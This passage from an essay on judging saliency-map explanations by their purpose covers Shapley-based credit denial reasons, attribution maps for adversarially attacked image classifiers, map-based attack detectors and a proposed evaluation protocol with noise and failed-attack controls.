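| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Infidelity is the average squared difference between an explanation's values and the actual drops in score. Sufficiency is how far the score falls when only the top two features remain, and comprehensiveness is how far it falls without them. Each explanation does best on one measure. The values in the explanation (12, 3, 2, 1) exactly match the drops in score from removing each feature on its own, but keeping only its top two features leaves a score of 1.

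Even when nothing is wrong with the model or the arithmetic, an explanation that highlights two features could mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it. These are different claims. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that evaluators should justify their choice of measure by how people will use the explanation.

### Credit denials

Their main case is the notice US lenders must send when they turn down an applicant. The notice must give the "principal reasons" for the denial, and these must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. The notices are meant to discourage discrimination and to show applicants where they fell short, so they can improve their application or correct an error.

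Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons when a machine-learning model makes the decision. They compare the applicant with a reference profile that the lender would approve. They switch factors from the reference's values to the applicant's, one at a time and in every possible order, and average each factor's effect on the predicted log-odds of default. These averages, called Shapley values, add up to the difference in predicted log-odds between the two profiles. The notice names the factors with the largest values.

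The purpose of the notice helps settle which reference to use. An applicant who wants to qualify needs to know what separated them from approval, not from an outstanding applicant. Shanklin and colleagues therefore favour a reference close to the approval threshold. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this, but its published illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every predictor. The official guidance partly supports the closer reference. One of its two example methods compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, but the other uses the average of all applicants, so the rules permit the closer reference without requiring it.

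The purpose does not determine how to treat factors that interact. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments and recent credit inquiries independently add 3 and 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of available credit | 2 | 4 |
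| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries, although correcting either of the other factors would help more. If the figure for credit use were a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. But ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also fail. If a penalty applies whenever either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking treats both as having no effect. Shanklin and colleagues leave this question open.

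### From credit notices to fooled networks

Shanklin and colleagues do not discuss adversarial examples, so applying their argument to fooled networks extends it beyond their results. The approved applicant corresponds to the picture that an evaluator compares with the attacked one. An evaluator who wants to know why the answer changed would naturally choose the clean picture.

In the earlier two-feature example, suppose we use Integrated Gradients to explain B's lead over A on the attacked input. With (0, 0) as the baseline, the map is (−1.0, 1.7), which explains why B leads. With the clean input (1, 1) as the baseline, the map is (1.0, 0.7), which explains what the attack changed.

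Interactions between regions are a problem here too. Suppose an attack changes both a crow and the sky behind it, and the network outputs "teapot" only if both have changed. Restoring either region would bring back "crow", but a method that divides the joint effect equally would give each region only half the credit. An evaluator looking for a repair and one dividing up the change in the logits could reasonably rate the same map differently.

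The purpose does settle whether the map should respond to the attack at all:

| Use | What to explain | What should happen after a successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the cause of an error | The attack class over the original class | The map changes with the evidence |
| Detecting tampering | Anything computable from the received picture | The map differs from those of ordinary pictures |
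| Locating an object | The object's class, or no class | The map stays on the object |

A program that crops photographs around the main object needs only the object's location. Its developers can judge a map by how well it overlaps the object, and they have no reason to want it to move when the label changes. An engineer trying to find out why a network labeled an image "teapot" needs a map that does move when the label changes.

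Elisha and colleagues also want evaluators to start from the user's question, and they add that the question can be broad or narrow. "Why a dog?" and "Why a husky?" need different maps. If an attack changes a network's answer from one breed of dog to another, the answer to the broader question doesn't change. A map for "dog" could then stay the same and still explain why the network classifies the image as a dog, but it couldn't explain the change of breed.

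Elisha and colleagues' experiments also show how easily evaluators can pick a measure for the wrong reason. On ImageNet pictures with a ResNet-50, a method called Iterated Integrated Attributions beat Grad-CAM by 25.07 to 22.64 on their new measure for contrastive questions. On an older contrastive measure, Grad-CAM won by 8.15 to 7.85. They are suspicious of the older measure, partly because the maps from Iterated Integrated Attributions look focused and contrastive. Evaluators can't tell from a map's appearance which measure is right about the network, though focused maps may be easier to read.

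### Detecting attacks from maps

Detecting attacks is the only use for which it doesn't matter whether a map changed because of the pixels or because a different class won. A detector doesn't have the clean picture to compare against, so it needs a reliable difference between the maps of attacked pictures and those of ordinary ones. Even a map that changes completely under attack is useless for detection if it ends up looking like the map of an ordinary picture, such as one of a teapot.

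Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency*, trained a network to detect attacked pictures using both the picture and its gradient map. The network was right at least 99% of the time on handwritten digits, 91–98% on CIFAR-10 and 84–94% on ten ImageNet classes. With one-step attacks on CIFAR-10, a detector trained on the smallest of four perturbation sizes scored 89–91% on all four, but one trained on the largest scored only 58% on the smallest.

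These results don't show how much the maps contributed. The same researchers had caught 99.0% of attacked pictures with a simpler detector that used only features from a network's first layer. They added the maps because an attacker who knew about the simpler detector could almost always fool both it and the classifier at once. They argued that existing attacks of this kind would not work directly on the new detector, but they did not report an attack designed for it.

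In *ML-LOO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) objected that the additional network could itself be attacked. Their own detector starts with a simpler measurement, setting one pixel at a time to a reference value such as zero and recording how far the predicted class's probability falls. These values varied more within attacked pictures than within natural ones, so the detector flags a picture if the gap between their 25th and 75th percentiles is too large.

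This use requires raw maps, because rescaling can erase differences in spread. The values (0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) differ tenfold in spread, but dividing each set by its largest value makes them identical. The statistic also failed when an attack made the network very confident in the wrong answer. Yang and colleagues therefore computed similar maps for units in the middle layers, which still showed signs of uncertainty, and trained a simple classifier to combine their spreads.

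Attacks Meet Interpretability, another detector from 2018, shows why tests of detectors need pictures that have not fooled the network. It works on face recognition. It strengthens the units that respond to features such as eyes and noses, weakens the others, and flags the picture if the network's answer changes. Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, tried to reproduce its results. For one attack that adds a patch to the picture, the published detection rate was 97%, but they got 19% with the default settings. They matched the published rates for six attacks only after lowering one parameter from its default of 60 to values between 8 and 19, chosen separately for different attacks. Results also varied with the operating system and the software library.

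Ma and Ye point out that the original test set contained only adversarial examples, so it could not reveal false alarms. In their own results, with the parameter set to 5, the detector caught all 1,320 pictures that had fooled the network but also flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 pictures that the network had classified correctly, a false alarm rate of 92%.

Su and Luo, whose detector uses the balance of positive and negative evidence, acknowledge not comparing it with dedicated detectors. Several of those no longer use saliency maps. *GradID* (2025) examines gradients with respect to the network's weights instead of the pixels, and reports detecting over 92% of attacks on CIFAR-10, though mostly attacks not designed to evade the detector. *GraphRectify* (2026) uses the network's internal representations and tests the detector against attackers who try to fool it and the classifier together. *Detecting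 Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) also includes such a test, and reports that detectors trained only on PGD attacks still worked well on four other types. Anyone proposing a map as an alarm should compare it with such detectors on both clean and attacked pictures, and test it against attackers who know how it works.

### Deciding whether to trust an answer

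A person deciding whether to accept a label mainly needs to know whether it is right. A map centred on a crow can expose the label "teapot" as a mistake, but the person could usually see the crow without the map. If the wrong label is "magpie", a map centred on the bird looks reasonable. If the picture is a medical scan that the person can't interpret alone, a well-placed map gives little warning that the diagnosis is wrong.

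The evidence from user studies is mixed. In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (2021), Folke, Li and colleagues asked people to predict how a classifier would label ordinary photographs and natural adversarial images, which are unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. Saliency maps helped people catch the classifier's errors better than example pictures did. But *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of 68 user studies of saliency maps, found that maps had no effect more often than they helped, and sometimes made people perform worse. Maps also led people to agree with wrong or uncertain predictions.

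This is a reason to be careful with maps that stay on the object. They may make the picture easier to read, as the restored maps of Debiased-CAM did under weak blur, but they may also make a wrong label look better supported. A warning that the picture may have been altered, or that two classes have nearly equal scores, would address the decision more directly. A contrast map could then help the person compare the two classes.

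An experiment with people could test whether any of this improves decisions. It should include right and wrong labels, compare each kind of map with no map, and count how often people accept wrong answers and reject right ones. An experiment that measures only satisfaction or trust could favour a map that makes people trust a fooled network.

### Testing with inputs that the network can handle

Even when the purpose is clear, the altered pictures used in a test can mislead. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a faithful explanation. The explanation must predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes when someone alters the input or an internal variable, and the alteration must be of a kind the model was trained to handle.

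The language model Steerling-8B learned by reconstructing text in which a mask had replaced some of the words or word pieces, so replacing a word with the mask to measure its importance gives the model familiar input. Most image classifiers are not trained this way. If an evaluator blacks out part of a photograph, the classifier's score may fall because evidence has been removed or because the network reacts oddly to the black patch.

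Blacking out a region of an attacked picture removes both the perturbation and whatever the region shows, while restoring the clean picture's pixels there removes only the perturbation.

Ordinary classifiers are not trained on attacked or partly restored pictures either, so this test does not fully meet Madsen and colleagues' condition. The test has to include the attacked picture because the evaluator wants to explain it, but it does not need black patches, which would add another source of strange behaviour. Training the classifier on masked pictures would make black patches less unusual as inputs, but it would also produce a different network, which the original attack might not fool.

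### When behaviour and maps improve separately

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, show why a saliency map that highlights the object is weak evidence that the network relies on the object. They put pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in training but have nothing to do with the clothing. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, the type of background, or a tint over the whole picture. Controlling these cues let them test whether a network used the clothing or the shortcut.

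The training that most improved the maps did not improve the network's behaviour the most. One kind of training showed the network the clothing with everything else removed. This raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average when the shortcuts no longer predicted the label. Other training penalised maps that marked anything outside the clothing. It increased the share of the map on the clothing by up to 14 points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points.

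Faithfulness did not reliably improve with either. Dembinsky and colleagues measured it by altering features in the order the map ranked them and checking whether the highest-ranked ones affected the output most. When the background matched the label 95% of the time in training, showing the network only the clothing improved accuracy and reliance on the clothing, but faithfulness fell for all six saliency methods. In another case, a combination of training methods improved accuracy, reliance on the clothing and the placement of the maps, but faithfulness still fell. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the maps had shifted towards the clothing more than the network's behaviour had.

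The study did not include adversarial attacks, but the same mistake is possible with them. If training keeps a map on the crow during an attack, an evaluator still has to check whether the network uses the crow. Dembinsky and colleagues checked what their network used by giving it only the clothing or only the shortcut and measuring its accuracy on each. They recommend that evaluators of such training state whether they are testing accuracy, reliance on the right evidence, plausibility or faithfulness.

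### A test with both classes and two controls

The following test is a proposal for evaluating a saliency method when the clean picture and both classes are known. It combines comparisons that earlier studies made separately or left out.

1. Write down what the map is for and which results would count as failure.
2. Compute maps for the original class and the attack class on both the clean and the attacked picture. Record both logits each time. Display the maps once with raw values on a shared scale and once normalised.
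3. Subtract the raw map for the original class from the raw map for the attack class, in that order on both pictures.
4. Repeat these steps with random noise of the same size as the attack, and with failed attacks of the same size.
5. Put the clean pixels back where the contrast map changed most. Check whether this reduces the attack class's lead more than restoring the same number of randomly chosen pixels does.

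An evaluator can make noise of equal size by changing each pixel value by the same amount as the attack did, but in a random direction. The evaluator should then clip any values outside the permitted range, in both the noisy image and the attacked one. The noise is a useful control only if the network keeps its original answer.

The evaluator must also choose carefully how to measure the change. The table shows what happens when the attack from the two-feature example is applied and then one or both of its changes are reversed. The contrast map is the contribution map for B minus the one for A.

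| Change to the input | Answer | Change in the contrast map | Sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, 0.7), the attack | B | (1.0, 0.7) | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| (0.5, 0.7) | A | (−1.0, 0.7) | −0.3 | 1.7 |
| (−0.5, −0.7) | A | (1.0, −0.7) | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| (0.5, −0.7) | A | (−1.0, −0.7) | −1.7 | 1.7 |

The sum of absolute values is the same in every case, although only the attack changes the answer. An evaluator who used this sum alone would conclude that the map responds no more to the attack than to noise, even though the map is exactly right. The signed sum distinguishes the attack from noise, but in a complete map it equals the change in the logits and gives no information about location.

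A better approach is to add up the signed changes within small patches and compare the patches. The effects of an attack's many small changes tend to add up, while those of random noise mostly cancel. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels has 768 colour values. If all of them contributed equally in a linear classifier, their total effect would be about 28 times as large under the attack as under typical noise.

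The main patterns would have different meanings:

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The winning class's map changes, but each class's own map stays the same | The change of class caused the apparent movement |
| The raw maps change, but the normalised maps do not | The evidence changed in strength but not in position |
| The original class's map and logit stay steady, while the attack class's logit rises | Evidence for the object survived, but the attack class overtook it |
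| The contrast map stays the same although the attack class's lead has changed | The map does not show what changed the decision |
| The patches change as much under noise as under the attack | The movement is not specific to the attack |
| The contrast map changes much more under the attack, and restoring the marked pixels works better than restoring random ones | The map has found places where the attack affected the decision |

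A contrast map that stays the same when the network's answer changes, such as one made from a linear classifier's gradients, doesn't explain that change. It may still correctly show what the network is sensitive to.

Failed attacks need a different standard from noise. A failed attack may raise the attack class's logit considerably without making it the highest. Piland and colleagues warn that a map of a single logit can miss such a change. A good contrast map should reflect how far the attack class closed the gap. If the map changes abruptly only when the label does, the method may be following the label instead of the evidence. Fixing both classes and their order, as in the third step, helps prevent this.

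The test should cover many images and report weak and strong attacks separately. It should also include a network with random weights. If the saliency map for that network shows the object convincingly, the method may be copying the image.

### Whether any method could pass

If methods are judged by their purpose, a developer might justify almost any method by finding a purpose that suits it. This worry has some basis. Dembinsky and colleagues found that the kind of training that looked best could depend on whether they chose training settings for accuracy, plausibility or faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues also note that ambiguity in explanations can let companies choose ones that are hard to contest.

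Each purpose rules out some methods. A map that always marks the centre of the picture is stable, but it can't locate an object near the edge. Eigen-CAM may find the main object in a photograph, but it can't look for one that the user names. RelEx's masks also succeed for classes that the network did not choose, so they can't explain its choice. Guided backpropagation might be useful for drawing an object's outline, but ordinary edge detection can also do that without a neural network.

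The person who relies on the map should choose its purpose before seeing the results. In the credit case, the law largely determines that purpose. Image classifiers often have no such rule, but if developers present a map as the reason for a network's answer, it should have to pass the test for explaining that answer, even if it is also good at finding the object.
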